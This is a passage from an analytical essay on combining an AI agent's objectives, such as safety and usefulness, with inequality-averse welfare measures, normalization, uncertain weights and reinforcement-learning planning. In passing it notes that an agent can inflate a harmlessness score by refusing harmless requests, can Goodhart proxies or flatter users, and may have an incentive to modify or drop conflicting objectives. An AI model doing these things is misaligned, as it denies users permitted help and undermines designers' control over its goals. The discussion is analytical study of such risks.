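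Nebel avoids Arrow's result in a similar way. A rule can give each entry its own pass mark, count how many entries exceed theirs, and let one entry break ties. With pass marks of 2 on safety and 2 on usefulness, Q passes both and P passes only one, so Q wins. The rule never compares safety with usefulness, and if someone relabels the safety scores, the pass mark changes with them. An ordinal scale is enough for this rule, just as a collector who wants minerals above a certain hardness doesn't need to know how much harder one is than another.

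The weak point of this reply is the source of the special amounts. Nebel accepts that, other things being equal, a theory without them is preferable. They are less mysterious for an agent than for a theory of ethics, since a designer can set a pass mark for safety on engineering grounds. But they also determine how the objectives compare, which the scales alone did not. If a designer divides each objective by its own reference amount, a change of unit no longer matters, because the reference amount changes too. However, the ordinary Gini favors Q when both reference amounts are 1, and P when the reference amount for safety is raised to 10. The designer still has to explain why the reference amount of safety should count as much as the reference amount of usefulness.

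### Normalizing by the range of the options

Designers often try to avoid this question by normalizing. *Range scaling* sets each objective's lowest score among the available options to 0 and its highest to 1:

normalized score = (score − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

Normalizing the scores cancels out any change of unit or zero point. D'Aspremont and Gevers discuss the version that adds up the normalized scores, called *relative utilitarianism*, and note Arrow's criticism that adding an option everyone considers worst can change the order of the top options.

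If P and Q are the only options, P is worst on safety and best on usefulness, so it becomes (0, 1), and Q becomes (1, 0). They tie under every anonymous measure. Any two plans would tie this way if each is better on one of two objectives, even if one is slightly more useful and the other vastly safer.

Adding a third option breaks the tie, and which way it breaks depends on the option added. The table gives the normalized scores, with the ordinary Gini in parentheses.

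| Options | P | Q | Higher of P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | (0, 1) (0.25) | (1, 0) (0.25) | tie |
| P, Q and (1, 0) | (0, 1) (0.25) | (1, 0.5) (0.625) | Q |
| P, Q and (16, 0) | (0, 1) (0.25) | (0.1, 0.5) (0.20) | P |

The option (1, 0) is no safer than P and less useful, so no sensible agent would choose it, but it settles the choice between P and Q. It lowers the bottom of the usefulness range, which puts Q's usefulness halfway up. The option (16, 0), which ties with P for first place, also raises the top of the safety range and so reduces Q's lead on safety to 0.1. An agent that looks for more options before deciding could therefore change its mind about the ones it already has. Someone who can add options could steer its choice by adding one they don't expect it to pick.

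Range scaling avoids Arrow's theorem only by dropping the assumption that the ranking of two options depends on their scores alone. Voting methods such as the Borda count also drop this assumption. Standardizing rewards by their mean and standard deviation also makes the result depend on which responses were sampled.

Rescaling each objective so that the worst option scores zero also combines badly with the Atkinson measure, because at ε of 1 or more, a single zero makes an option's whole aggregate zero. A plan that is last on speed by a millisecond then ranks no higher than a plan that is worst on every objective. The geometric mean gains nothing from this rescaling, since its ranking of options already didn't depend on units.

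If the ends of each range are fixed in advance, the ranking of two plans no longer depends on which other plans are available. D'Aspremont and Gevers suggest that Arrow's criticism is much weaker if the worst imaginable outcome for each person is always part of the comparison. For an agent, safety could run from a defined worst case to a defined best case. The choice of ends then has to be justified, because it can change which plan wins. If both objectives run from 0 to 5, Q beats P under the ordinary Gini by 0.5 to 0.4. Raising the top of the safety range to 10 makes P win by 0.325 to 0.3125.

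### What a designer has to justify

Each measure makes different assumptions about the objectives' scales. A weighted sum needs an exchange rate between a point of safety and a point of usefulness that holds at every level, but it doesn't matter where each scale puts its zero. The geometric mean needs no exchange rate, but zero has to mean the same kind of thing on every objective, because the measure treats a fall from 2 to 1 as equally serious on all of them. The minimum requires only that levels be comparable across objectives.

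The generalized Gini requires levels and differences to be comparable across objectives. A designer can establish both by choosing two outcomes on each objective, such as "barely acceptable" and "fully satisfactory", arguing that each is as good as its counterparts on the other objectives, and giving it the same number as those counterparts. Kolm-Pollak also requires these matched outcomes, plus a κ stated in the resulting unit. Atkinson with an ε other than 1 requires them too. Its ε doesn't depend on the unit, but the designer has to justify where the common zero is placed.

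None of this has to be exact. We can work out how far the safety scale would have to change before P caught up with Q:

| Measure | Q ranks higher if safety is multiplied by | P catches up if safety rises in both plans by |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | any positive number | 0.5 points |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | less than 3 | 1.09 points |
| Kolm-Pollak, κ = 1 | 0.055 to 2.56 | 1.33 points |
| Ordinary Gini | more than 0.56 (except a tie at 5) | 1 point |

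A designer who is confident that the unit of safety is right to within a factor of 1.5 can choose Q under any of these four measures. The zero point needs more care, especially with the geometric mean. Changing the unit doesn't affect that measure, but moving the zero point of safety by half a point can erase Q's lead.

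## Whether axioms written for people hold for objectives

A designer who has settled the units and zero points can compare a point of safety with a point of usefulness, but still needs a reason to prefer the balanced plan Q. Economists appeal to justice. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* introduces the Pigou-Dalton principle as a requirement of distributive justice, which concerns what people can claim from one another. Safety and usefulness have no claims on each other, so if the axioms hold for objectives, it must be for another reason.

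### Equitable optimization

Engineers who optimize several criteria at once usually assume the criteria are incomparable, so they apply only the Pareto test. Kostreva and Ogryczak (1999), in *Linear optimization with multiple equitable criteria*, added anonymity and the strict Pigou-Dalton principle. They call an option *equitably efficient* if no other option beats it under every ranking that satisfies these axioms.

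One of their examples has two costs, so lower numbers are better. The Pareto test keeps every option on the line segments from (0, 21) to (3, 12) and from (3, 12) to (18, 0). With two costs, the stricter test compares only the total and the larger cost. These are 15 and 12 at (3, 12), and 16 and 8 at (8, 8). The stricter test keeps only the options on the segment between those two points, endpoints included. It rejects (18, 0), whose total and larger cost are both 18.

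That is reasonable if the costs are two villages' distances from a clinic. But if the first cost is minutes of delay and the second is the number of accidents, the axioms rule out the only option without accidents.

Kostreva and Ogryczak limit their method to what they call uniform criteria, and most of their applications involve people, such as the users of a service center. The exception is fitting a curve to data, where the objectives are the errors at different data points and the usual approach gives no reason to treat one error differently from another. Under the conditions in *Inequality measures and equitable approaches to location problems* (Ogryczak, 2000), the objectives must share a scale, have directly comparable values, and be equally important. Errors at different data points can meet all three conditions, but safety and usefulness may not.

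Kostreva and Ogryczak also argue that anyone who combines criteria into one number has already made their units uniform, usually without considering the implications. Kostreva, Ogryczak and Wierzbicki (2004) likewise observe that aggregation forces criteria to be comparable. That is a fair point, but comparable criteria need not be equally important, as any weighted sum with unequal weights shows.

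Even comparability is harder to establish for objectives than for people. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, treat each dimension of a concept such as democracy or welfare as if it were an individual with its own ranking. They point out that everyone's well-being plausibly has the same type of scale, but that the scale types of dimensions may differ. Pleasure might have a ratio scale, for example, while the contemplation of beauty has only an ordinal one. An agent's objectives could easily be as mixed, for instance if one is measured by counting accidents and another by surveying users. *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* finds that when each person's welfare has several dimensions, attractive rules depend on comparability across the dimensions as well as across people.

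### Pareto and anonymity

Even the Pareto axiom, which looks safest, can fail for an agent's objectives, because it assumes that more is always better. That is true of a person's well-being by definition, but not of every score, since an agent can raise its harmlessness score by refusing harmless requests. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, list objectives with an upper bound or a target level among the open questions for agents that learn from several rewards. The designer can usually restore the axiom by scoring how close the agent comes to the target.

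Anonymity is harder to defend. Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny (2008), in *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria decision aiding*, consider it irrelevant when criteria differ in importance, and they warn against crude transpositions from voters to criteria. They also note that a decision-maker who hesitates between two options may be sure about other pairs, whereas in an election no overall preference exists before the votes are combined. Analysts use those sure judgments to set an aggregator's parameters. A designer who is sure that P is worse than its mirror image can therefore reject anonymity at once.

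Unequal weights can make some objectives count more than others, but high inequality aversion can override them. Suppose a plan scores 5 on safety, 5 on usefulness and 0.1 on humor, and humor has 1 percent of the weight, with the rest split equally. The weighted Atkinson equivalent is 4.81 at ε = 1 and 3.36 at ε = 2. At ε = 2, a plan that scores 3.5 on everything therefore ranks higher, even though it is 1.5 points worse on both safety and usefulness. At ε = 5 the equivalent is 0.32, and as ε approaches infinity the weights cease to have any effect.

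### Diminishing returns

As with Dalton's cultivator, diminishing returns could justify evening out the scores without any appeal to fairness.

The objection is that diminishing returns belong inside each objective's own scale. Suppose the good from each objective is the square root of its score. Adding the roots ranks P above Q, 3.24 to 3.16. If the designer converts the scores to roots and then applies an Atkinson measure with ε = 0.5, which takes the root again, the designer counts diminishing returns twice. This is equivalent to applying ε = 0.75 to the original scores, and it ranks Q above P.

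Welfare measures for people can use two curves. The first converts income into well-being, and the second gives extra weight to people whose well-being is low. If each objective's score already measures the good it does, the second curve no longer has this purpose, because objectives are not people who can be worse off than others. Using the same curve for every objective also assumes that they all have diminishing returns at the same rate. Safety might matter a great deal up to some level and hardly at all beyond it, while further gains in usefulness remain just as valuable.

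This dispute has arisen over the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme uses to compare countries. The index combines life expectancy, schooling and income, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It was the arithmetic mean of the three scores until 2010, when it became their geometric mean. In *Recasting Human Development Measures*, Anand (2018) recommends returning to the arithmetic mean. Both versions use the logarithm of income, so a doubling of income always counted the same under the old index. The geometric mean adds a second layer of diminishing returns.

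It also changes the value of a year of life. The old index counted an extra year equally everywhere, which Anand defends as an ethical principle. An extra year now counts for less where income or schooling is low. Zimbabwe's income per person in 2010 was $176, barely above the index's floor of $163, and its overall score was 0.14. Anand cites a calculation by Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, that with income and schooling unchanged, Zimbabwe would need a life expectancy of 154 years to reach the next lowest score, the Democratic Republic of Congo's 0.24.

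### Complements and substitutes

Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, defends the geometric mean on the grounds that an extra year of life is worth more to the person who lives it if it comes with a decent income and education. This defense does not rely on fairness between the components. He argues that concern for poor countries should enter later, when someone combines the countries' scores into a judgment about the world.

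Fleurbaey notes that inequality aversion and complementarity are formally the same. The parameter ε is the inverse of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one thing can replace another. Setting ε between people is an ethical judgment, but between the dimensions of one person's life, its value depends on what is good for that person, who can be asked. Some people want to do reasonably well in every domain, while others are content to succeed in one, and the transfer principle might even be reversed for the second group's goals.

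The right ε for an agent's objectives is therefore partly a question of fact. Suppose a task succeeds only if two independent steps both succeed. Success rates of 0.9 and 0.1 give an overall rate of 0.09, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The Pigou-Dalton principle and the geometric mean both rank these options correctly. Now suppose the scores are the fractions of dangerous actions caught by two independent safety checks, either of which is enough to stop an action. Checks that score 0.9 and 0.1 together stop 0.91 of dangerous actions, while two checks that score 0.5 stop only 0.75. In this case, the Pigou-Dalton principle and every inequality-averse measure rank the options in the wrong order.

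When an agent has several users and each user has several objectives, putting all the scores in one list mixes the ethical question of how to weigh users against each other with the factual question of how each user's objectives combine. For example, two users might each have a score for speed and one for accuracy, with scores of (4, 4) and (1, 1) in the first outcome and (4, 1) and (1, 4) in the second. Both outcomes contain the same four numbers, so any anonymous aggregator applied to the whole list ranks them equally. Fleurbaey's method combines each person's scores first and then combines the results across people. If we use the geometric mean for each user, the first outcome becomes (4, 1) and the second (2, 2). The mean across users favors the first outcome, 2.5 to 2, while an Atkinson measure with ε = 2 favors the second, 2 to 1.6. The first outcome, in which one user has the lower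 score on both objectives, ranks lower only if aversion to inequality between people is stronger than the complementarity within each person's scores.

### Not knowing the weights

A designer who is unsure how much each objective matters has another reason to choose Q. The philosopher John Rawls asked what kind of society people would choose if they didn't know their place in it. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) turns this question into a game. A player called the Dæmon creates a world, and then an opponent called the Angel decides which inhabitant the Dæmon becomes. The Angel picks whoever is worst off, so the Dæmon does best by maximizing the lowest score.

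Weakening the Angel produces milder measures. Suppose it must choose from a fixed set of lotteries over the inhabitants, and the Dæmon receives the expected score, which is a weighted sum. The set of permitted weights then determines the measure:

- One fixed list of weights gives the weighted mean.
- A minimum for each weight gives a mixture of the mean and the lowest score.
- One list of weights that the Angel can assign in any order gives the generalized Gini.

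For an agent, the Dæmon corresponds to a designer choosing a plan, and the Angel represents the designer's ignorance of the right weights. If the designer knows only that each objective deserves at least 0.3 of the weight, the worst case for P is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2, and Q is the safer choice. If the designer knows that each deserves at least 0.4, the worst case for P is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, and P is better than Q even in that case.

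The case that leads to the generalized Gini is strange for objectives, because the designer would have to know, for example, that one objective deserves three quarters of the weight without knowing which one. It is easier to imagine the case Cousins describes, in which the relative sizes of groups are known but their identities are not. A designer is more likely to have a rough range for each weight, which leads to the rule without anonymity that d'Aspremont and Gevers describe.

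Ignorance alone doesn't produce inequality aversion either. Suppose the three-quarter weight is equally likely to belong to safety or to usefulness. P is then worth 2 or 4, which averages to 3, and Q is worth 2.5 in both cases. A designer who maximizes expected value will choose P. The designer will choose Q only if they prepare for the worst case, which needs a separate justification. Cousins acknowledges Robert Nozick's criticism that Rawls's theory is too averse to risk, and offers the weaker Angels as a response.

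The game also doesn't explain the Atkinson measure. To get a power mean, Cousins has to build the curve into the Dæmon's payoff, either as diminishing returns or as concern for everyone in the world, because the Angel only chooses the weights. Adding a curve to the game that leads to the Gini gives a new family of measures, which sort the scores, weight them by rank and take a power mean. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4 and the geometric mean, P scores 1.50. Cousins knows of no axioms that single out this family. Only the mean and the minimum satisfy both the Gini axioms and the power mean axioms.

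The Kolm-Pollak measure does follow from uncertain weights, if the opponent can choose any weights but pays for moving away from equal ones. It is the lowest value that

Σ wᵢxᵢ + (1/κ) Σ wᵢ ln(n wᵢ)

can take when the weights add up to one. The second sum is zero for equal weights and grows as they become more lopsided. The weights that minimize the expression are the ones in the measure's gradient, 0.98 and 0.02 for P at κ = 1. The weighted sum is then 1.07 and the payment is 0.60, which add up to the familiar 1.67. A low κ makes lopsided weights expensive, so it suits a designer who is fairly confident that the objectives matter equally.

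### Imperfect proxies

Most scores are only proxies for what the designer wants. When an agent optimizes a proxy too hard, the proxy often stops tracking the real goal, a problem known as *Goodharting*. Smith and colleagues argue that using several objectives can protect against flaws in any one of them. For instance, an agent that pursues only human happiness might keep people in a "gilded cage", and a separate objective for autonomy would lower that outcome's score. But under a weighted sum, enough happiness still outweighs the lost autonomy. They therefore favor a curve with diminishing returns for gains and a penalty that grows exponentially for losses.

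The argument works best if high scores are less trustworthy than low ones. Suppose usefulness scores are accurate up to 3, but only half of each point above 3 reflects real usefulness. P's score of 5 should then be 4, which ties P with Q under the plain mean. If less than half is real, Q scores higher. This correction again belongs inside the usefulness scale and does not depend on whether safety is higher or lower. Applying the same curve to all objectives crudely protects designers who don't know where each proxy starts to fail, but it also makes an agent more sensitive to errors in low scores, such as those from a noisy reward signal.

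With many objectives, strong aversion to losses may also stop an agent from acting. Smith and colleagues call this decision paralysis and suggest that it could be a useful moment to ask a human. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 on all 50 objectives, and any action has an independent 5 percent chance of lowering each score. About 92 percent of actions will lower at least one score, and an agent that ranks options by their lowest score will reject all of those. Impartiality between people can also block a policy that harms someone, but it does so to protect a person, while the agent may be protecting a score that hardly matters.

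### Separability

The case for separability is strong when the unchanged entry is a person whose life will be the same either way, but an objective whose value stays the same can still change how much the others matter.

In the earlier example of two safety checks, suppose a plan's value is its usefulness multiplied by the share of dangerous actions that the checks stop. The cautious plan has a usefulness of 5 and a first check that catches 90% of dangerous actions. The other plan has a usefulness of 8 and a first check that catches 50%. If neither plan has a second check, the cautious plan scores higher, 4.5 to 4. If both have a second check that catches 90% of what the first misses, the more useful plan scores higher, 7.6 to 4.95, because the first check now adds little. The ranking should depend on the second check, as it does here, even though that check is the same in both plans.

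No separable aggregator of the three scores can represent this. The generalized Gini doesn't help either, because its weights don't depend on what the objectives do. The solution is to combine the two checks into a protection score first, using a formula that fits how they work, and then combine that score with usefulness. Separability is a reasonable requirement when each entry stands for a different purpose, but not when several are means to the same one.

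Anand's practical reason for preferring a plain sum is that it shows how much each component contributes to the total. With a geometric mean, only the logarithm can be broken down this way. An engineer who combined objectives with a geometric mean would have the same difficulty working out which objective was responsible for a rise in reward.

### Counting an objective twice

Designers can split one objective into two without noticing. For example, three of the five signals used to train Verma's search agent penalized some aspect of searching. If a designer scores usefulness twice, P becomes (1, 5, 5) and Q becomes (2.5, 2.5, 2.5).

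| Measure | P, usefulness counted once | P, usefulness counted twice | Higher after duplication | Copies of usefulness at which P beats Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3.67 | P | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 2.24 | 2.92 | P | 2 |
| Ordinary Gini | 2.00 | 2.78 | P | 2 |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 1.67 | 2.14 | Q | 4 |
| Kolm-Pollak, κ = 1 | 1.67 | 2.06 | Q | 4 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | Q | never |

Adding one copy of an objective reverses the ranking under the geometric mean and the Gini, even though the plans haven't changed. Under Kolm-Pollak with κ = 1, one extra copy leaves the ranking unchanged, but four copies put P ahead there too. Only the minimum gives the same ranking however many copies are added.

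The same arithmetic is correct for people. If the second 5 belongs to another person, P benefits two people instead of one, and the aggregate score should reflect that. Unlike the number of people, the number of objectives depends on how the designer wrote the list.

Weights can correct for an exact duplicate of an objective. Ogryczak treats a client with an integer weight as that many identical clients at the same place, and a designer can do the reverse by splitting one objective's weight among its copies. Giving safety half the weight and each copy of usefulness a quarter brings P back to 2.24 under the geometric mean and 1.67 under Kolm-Pollak. For the Gini, the curve that assigns weights by importance as well as rank brings P back to 2.0.

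Another remedy is to duplicate safety as well, so that P becomes (1, 1, 5, 5). This restores the original value under every measure in the table, but not under every generalized Gini. If each weight is half the one before, as in the 2020 experiments by Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, the value of P falls from 2.33 as (1, 5) to 1.8 as (1, 1, 5, 5).

Partial overlap is harder to fix. Suppose the two usefulness scores are user ratings and tasks finished. They agree on most plans, and there each should get half the weight given to usefulness. They differ when an agent flatters its users, and then the designer may want tasks finished to count for much more. No fixed weights suit both kinds of plan. It is better to combine the overlapping scores into one usefulness score before comparing it with safety, but the designer has to recognize the overlap first.

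Removing an objective can also change the result. Without safety, P's geometric mean would rise from 2.24 to 5. Smith and colleagues warn that an agent whose objectives conflict strongly could have an incentive to modify or eliminate some of them. Inequality aversion increases the incentive to eliminate a low-scoring objective. Dropping safety raises P's score by 2 points under the mean and by 4 under the minimum.

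### An objective that is hard to improve

Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 units of effort to divide between usefulness and safety. Each unit adds 1 point of usefulness or 0.1 points of safety, and both start at zero. Under the Atkinson measure, the best division makes the last bit of effort equally valuable on both objectives. If aᵢ is the number of points per unit of effort and bᵢ the effort spent, this means that

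aᵢ(aᵢbᵢ)^(−ε)

must be the same for both. The effort on each objective is therefore proportional to aᵢ^((1−ε)/ε), with these results:

| ε | Effort spent on safety | Safety score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 0.09 | 9.09 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 76% | 0.76 | 2.40 |
| infinity | 91% | 0.91 | 0.91 |

An objective that is harder to improve gets less effort when ε is below 1 and more when ε is above 1. If each unit of effort added only 0.01 points of safety, safety would get 1 percent of the effort at ε = 0.5, half at ε = 1, and 91 percent at ε = 2.

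The other two measures divide the effort differently. The ordinary Gini puts all of it into usefulness, because the lower score counts only three times as much and takes ten times as much effort to raise. If the lower score's weight exceeds 10/11, the result jumps to equal scores, with 91 percent of the effort on safety. Kolm-Pollak at κ = 1 puts 70 percent on safety, but that share eventually falls to zero as safety becomes harder to improve. It is 53 percent when a unit of effort adds 0.01 points to the safety score, 8 percent at 0.0001, and zero below about 0.00005.

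Whether this is a fault depends partly on who or what the entries are. If one of two patients responds a tenth as well to treatment as the other, dividing the effort equally is at least defensible, because the patient who is harder to treat would otherwise get almost nothing. But concern for the worst-off needs a limit. Cousins shows that if we strengthen the Gini axioms so that some transfer to a worse-off person is always an improvement, however inefficient, the minimum is the only measure that satisfies them. Fleurbaey describes a similar conflict in choosing between two dying patients. One has had a worse life, which is a reason to give that patient priority, but would also spend any extra time in worse conditions, which is a reason to favor the other.

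The first of those reasons doesn't apply to objectives. A long run of bad safety scores doesn't create a claim to more effort, so only what the effort achieves matters. Spending 76 percent on safety could be right if a score of 0.5 means frequent disasters and 0.76 means few. The same division would be absurd if the objective that is harder to improve were humor. The figure of 0.1 points per unit also depends on the scale used for safety. Multiplying safety scores by 10 would make the two objectives equally easy to improve, and every Atkinson measure with ε above 0 would then divide the effort equally.

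A designer can do this calculation before training an agent. Raising ε from 1 to 2 gains 0.26 points of safety and loses 2.6 points of usefulness, and someone who knows what those points stand for can judge whether the trade is worth making.

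## Chance and time

The plans so far have had known scores, but an agent often has to choose without knowing what a plan's scores will be. Suppose one plan depends on a fair coin toss and scores (5, 0) on heads and (0, 5) on tails, while another scores (2, 2) for certain. We can apply an aggregator to the coin-toss plan in two ways.

If we average first, the toss's expected scores are (2.5, 2.5), which every measure values at 2.5, so the toss wins. This is the *welfare of expectations*. If we aggregate first, the ordinary Gini gives 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 on both heads and tails, so the average is 1.25 and the sure plan wins. This is *expected welfare*. Economists call the first approach *ex ante* and the second *ex post*, which Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain as judging before and after the uncertainty is resolved.

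| Measure | Toss, averaging first | Toss, aggregating first | Sure (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Geometric mean | 2.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Kolm-Pollak, κ = 1 | 2.5 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Ordinary Gini | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Minimum | 2.5 | 0 | 2 |

Only the mean always gives the same value for expected welfare and the welfare of expectations. The other measures are *concave*, meaning that their value for the average of two lists is at least the average of their values for each list. Expected welfare therefore never exceeds the welfare of expectations, a result known as Jensen's inequality.

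Expected welfare also depends on the scale the aggregator uses. Suppose a coin toss gives scores of (1, 1) or (9, 9), and the alternative is a certain (4, 4). The average of the toss's two geometric means is 5, so the toss ranks higher. If we instead average the logarithms and convert back, the toss is worth 3 and ranks lower. Taking logarithms doesn't change the ranking of plans with known scores, but here it adds risk aversion, even though the scores are equal within each outcome. A designer may want to set risk aversion separately from inequality aversion. One proposed objective for protecting people's power has separate parameters for risk and time.

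### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi first argued that only a weighted sum treats chance properly in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955). As *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) restates it, his theorem assumes that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries if everyone in it is. Social welfare must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities.

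To see why, let the scores in the coin toss be two people's utilities. Each person is indifferent between the toss and a sure 2.5, so society must be indifferent between the toss and a sure (2.5, 2.5). But society values the toss at the average value of its two outcomes, so the value of (2.5, 2.5) must lie halfway between the values of (5, 0) and (0, 5). The same reasoning applies to any two lists and their average, and only a weighted sum always gives the average list a value halfway between the other two.

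Anyone who uses a curved aggregator has to give up either expected utility for society, by using the welfare of expectations, or agreement with unanimous preferences, by using expected welfare. Expected welfare leads to choosing (2, 2) even though both people expect more from the toss.

Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, defended expected utility with the *sure-thing principle*, which he called "absolutely compelling" for serious policy decisions. Under this principle, an option that is better whichever way a coin lands is also better before the toss. The Gini ranks (2, 2) above both (5, 0) and (0, 5), so it should also rank (2, 2) above a coin toss between them. The welfare of expectations instead ranks the toss above (2, 2).

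When the entries are an agent's objectives, the sure-thing principle is the stronger of the two considerations. Safety and usefulness have no preferences, so there is no unanimous preference to respect. The designer will also get either (5, 0) or (0, 5), not their average, (2.5, 2.5).

The designer also has to check that expected scores are meaningful on each objective's scale. An even chance of 0 or 5 on safety may be worse than a sure 2.5, and if so, the designer needs to convert the safety scale before averaging. Mongin and Pivato stress that Harsanyi's results don't extend well to the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, where probabilities are personal beliefs. This weakness matters less for a single agent that uses one set of probabilities for all its objectives.

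### Fair chances

The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967 with an example that Epstein and Segal retell. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A, an outcome written as the list (1, 0), or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If society ranks lotteries by expected utility and treats A and B alike, it must be indifferent between the two policies, because exactly one of them gets the good either way. Many people would prefer the toss because it gives both citizens a fair chance.

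Expected welfare doesn't meet this objection, however inequality-averse the welfare measure is. Under the ordinary Gini, for example, both policies have an expected welfare of 0.25. Applying the measure to expected scores instead meets the objection, because the toss has expected scores of (0.5, 0.5) and so a welfare of 0.5.

A court case from the 1840s illustrates the intuition. After a shipwreck in 1841, a sailor named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, because only a lottery would have put people with equal rights on an equal footing. He added that a lottery guards against partiality.

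Harsanyi replied that nature already runs a lottery through the accidents of birth, and asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be any fairer. Epstein and Segal answer that a further lottery helps only when the competing claims are still balanced, and an earlier lottery, natural or artificial, may already have settled them. For society's ranking, they replace one axiom of expected utility theory with two others. One contradicts expected utility theory: if two policies are equally good and some people prefer one while others prefer the other, tossing a coin between them is better than either. The other is weaker than the axiom it replaces: mixing two equally good policies with odds of 2 to 1 is as good as mixing them with odds of 1 to 2. Social welfare must then be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. One version that treats everyone alike is

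welfare = mean² − K × variance

where K sets the aversion to inequality. With two people and K = 1, this equals the product of their utilities, so it ranks policies as the geometric mean does.

Diamond's argument has little force when the entries are objectives. People who lose a fair lottery at least had the same chance as everyone else, which respects their claim to the good. But if an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to neglect safety or usefulness, an accident does as much harm as it would have without the toss. The argument keeps its force when the entries are stakeholders, though even this is disputed. Fleurbaey defends an ex post approach for people and examines how it can allow for fair chances.

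Expected scores can be a good guide when the agent makes many small gambles whose results add up. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between the toss and (2, 2), and we apply the ordinary Gini to the final totals. Expected welfare from one toss is 1.25, compared with 2 from the sure pair. Four tosses give 8.125, just above the 8 from taking the sure pair four times, and 100 tosses give about 2.40 per toss. Over many tosses, heads and tails roughly balance, so applying the Gini to the expected totals gives nearly the same result as averaging the welfare of the possible totals. This reasoning doesn't apply to a rare disaster that no later success can offset.

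### Why planning backward fails

Reinforcement learning usually relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next situation, given the best available action. An agent can therefore plan backward from the end of a task without knowing how it will reach each point. This works when the goal is a plain sum of rewards, because rewards already collected add the same amount to every option.

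Under a curved aggregator, the best next step can depend on the past, as the earlier example with (10, 0) showed. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) give another example in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, which is simplest with two users. Chance gives one user a point, and then the agent gives a point to one of them. An agent that remembers who got the first point can always finish at (1, 1), where Nash welfare is 1. An agent that sees only the current situation will guess wrong half the time and finish at (2, 0) or (0, 2), where Nash welfare is 0. Its expected welfare is therefore 0.5, or 1/n in the version with n users.

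The agent without memory can do just as well when welfare is computed from expected totals. If it chooses at random, each user expects half a point from chance and half a point from the agent, so the expected totals are (1, 1). This illustrates the earlier result by Siddique, Weng and Zimmer that some memoryless randomized policy is always among the best for the welfare of expectations. The result holds because expected totals depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and a randomized policy can reproduce those frequencies without memory.

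Randomizing can be necessary to maximize the welfare of expectations. If the options are (5, 0) and (0, 5), for example, a fair coin flip gives each objective an expected value of 2.5, which an inequality-averse measure prefers to either option alone. Randomizing never increases expected welfare above that of the best single option, because an average of several options can't exceed the best of them, but the agent may need to remember what has already happened to maximize it.

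When the agent maximizes expected welfare, we can make Bellman's recursion work again by including the rewards collected so far in the situation. Each step's reward is then how much that step raises the aggregate. Under the ordinary Gini, going from (0, 0) to (5, 0) earns 1.25, and going on to (5, 5) earns another 3.75, for a total of 5, the value of (5, 5). But the agent must now distinguish every combination of past rewards, which can make the planning problem very large.

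### When the best plan changes

This repair doesn't work for the welfare of expectations, because the best choice after heads also depends on what the agent would have done after tails. Suppose the agent can act after the coin lands. On heads it can take (5, 0) or (2, 2), and on tails (0, 5) or (2, 2). Before the toss, the best plan is to take the unequal option either way, which gives expected scores of (2.5, 2.5). After heads, however, (5, 0) is worth 1.25 under the Gini and (2, 2) is worth 2. An agent that re-evaluates its options will therefore switch to (2, 2), and it will do the same after tails, so it always ends up with an outcome it ranked lower before the toss.

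Economists call this *time inconsistency*. It can arise without chance. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer give a three-state example, in a setting where later rewards count for less, in which the best plan from the first state is no longer best at the second. The problem disappears if the agent instead maximizes the Gini of its long-run average rewards and can always get back to the states that matter, because the best achievable average is then the same wherever it starts.

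Epstein and Segal consider a case with two people, one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. Social welfare is the product of the two people's utilities. The best initial plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, which gives both an expected utility of 7. After the toss, this plan leaves the winner with 12 and the loser with 2, for a product of 24. Giving the loser all the money would leave them with 10 and 3, for a product of 30, so a government that evaluates welfare afresh after the toss would break its promise to split the money. In Diamond's example, such a government would want to toss the coin again after every result and would never hand over the good.

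Their remedy is to update the welfare function after the toss, so that it takes account of what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. In the health example the new function is

u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂

where u₁ is the winner's utility and u₂ the loser's. It gives 172 to the original plan and 156 to the alternative, so the government keeps its promise. The loser had an equal chance of winning and receives less weight now for that reason.

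The remedy makes little sense for objectives. If the coin in our example landed heads, the agent would have to accept a score of 0 on one objective because that objective would have scored 5 on tails. Expected welfare avoids the problem as long as the agent keeps counting the rewards it has already collected.

### Maximizing expected welfare

Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every run. They compare a policy that gives two users (1, 0) or (0, 1) at random with one that always gives each user slightly less than 0.5. The random policy has slightly higher Nash welfare if each user's reward is averaged across runs before welfare is computed, but its Nash welfare in every run is zero.

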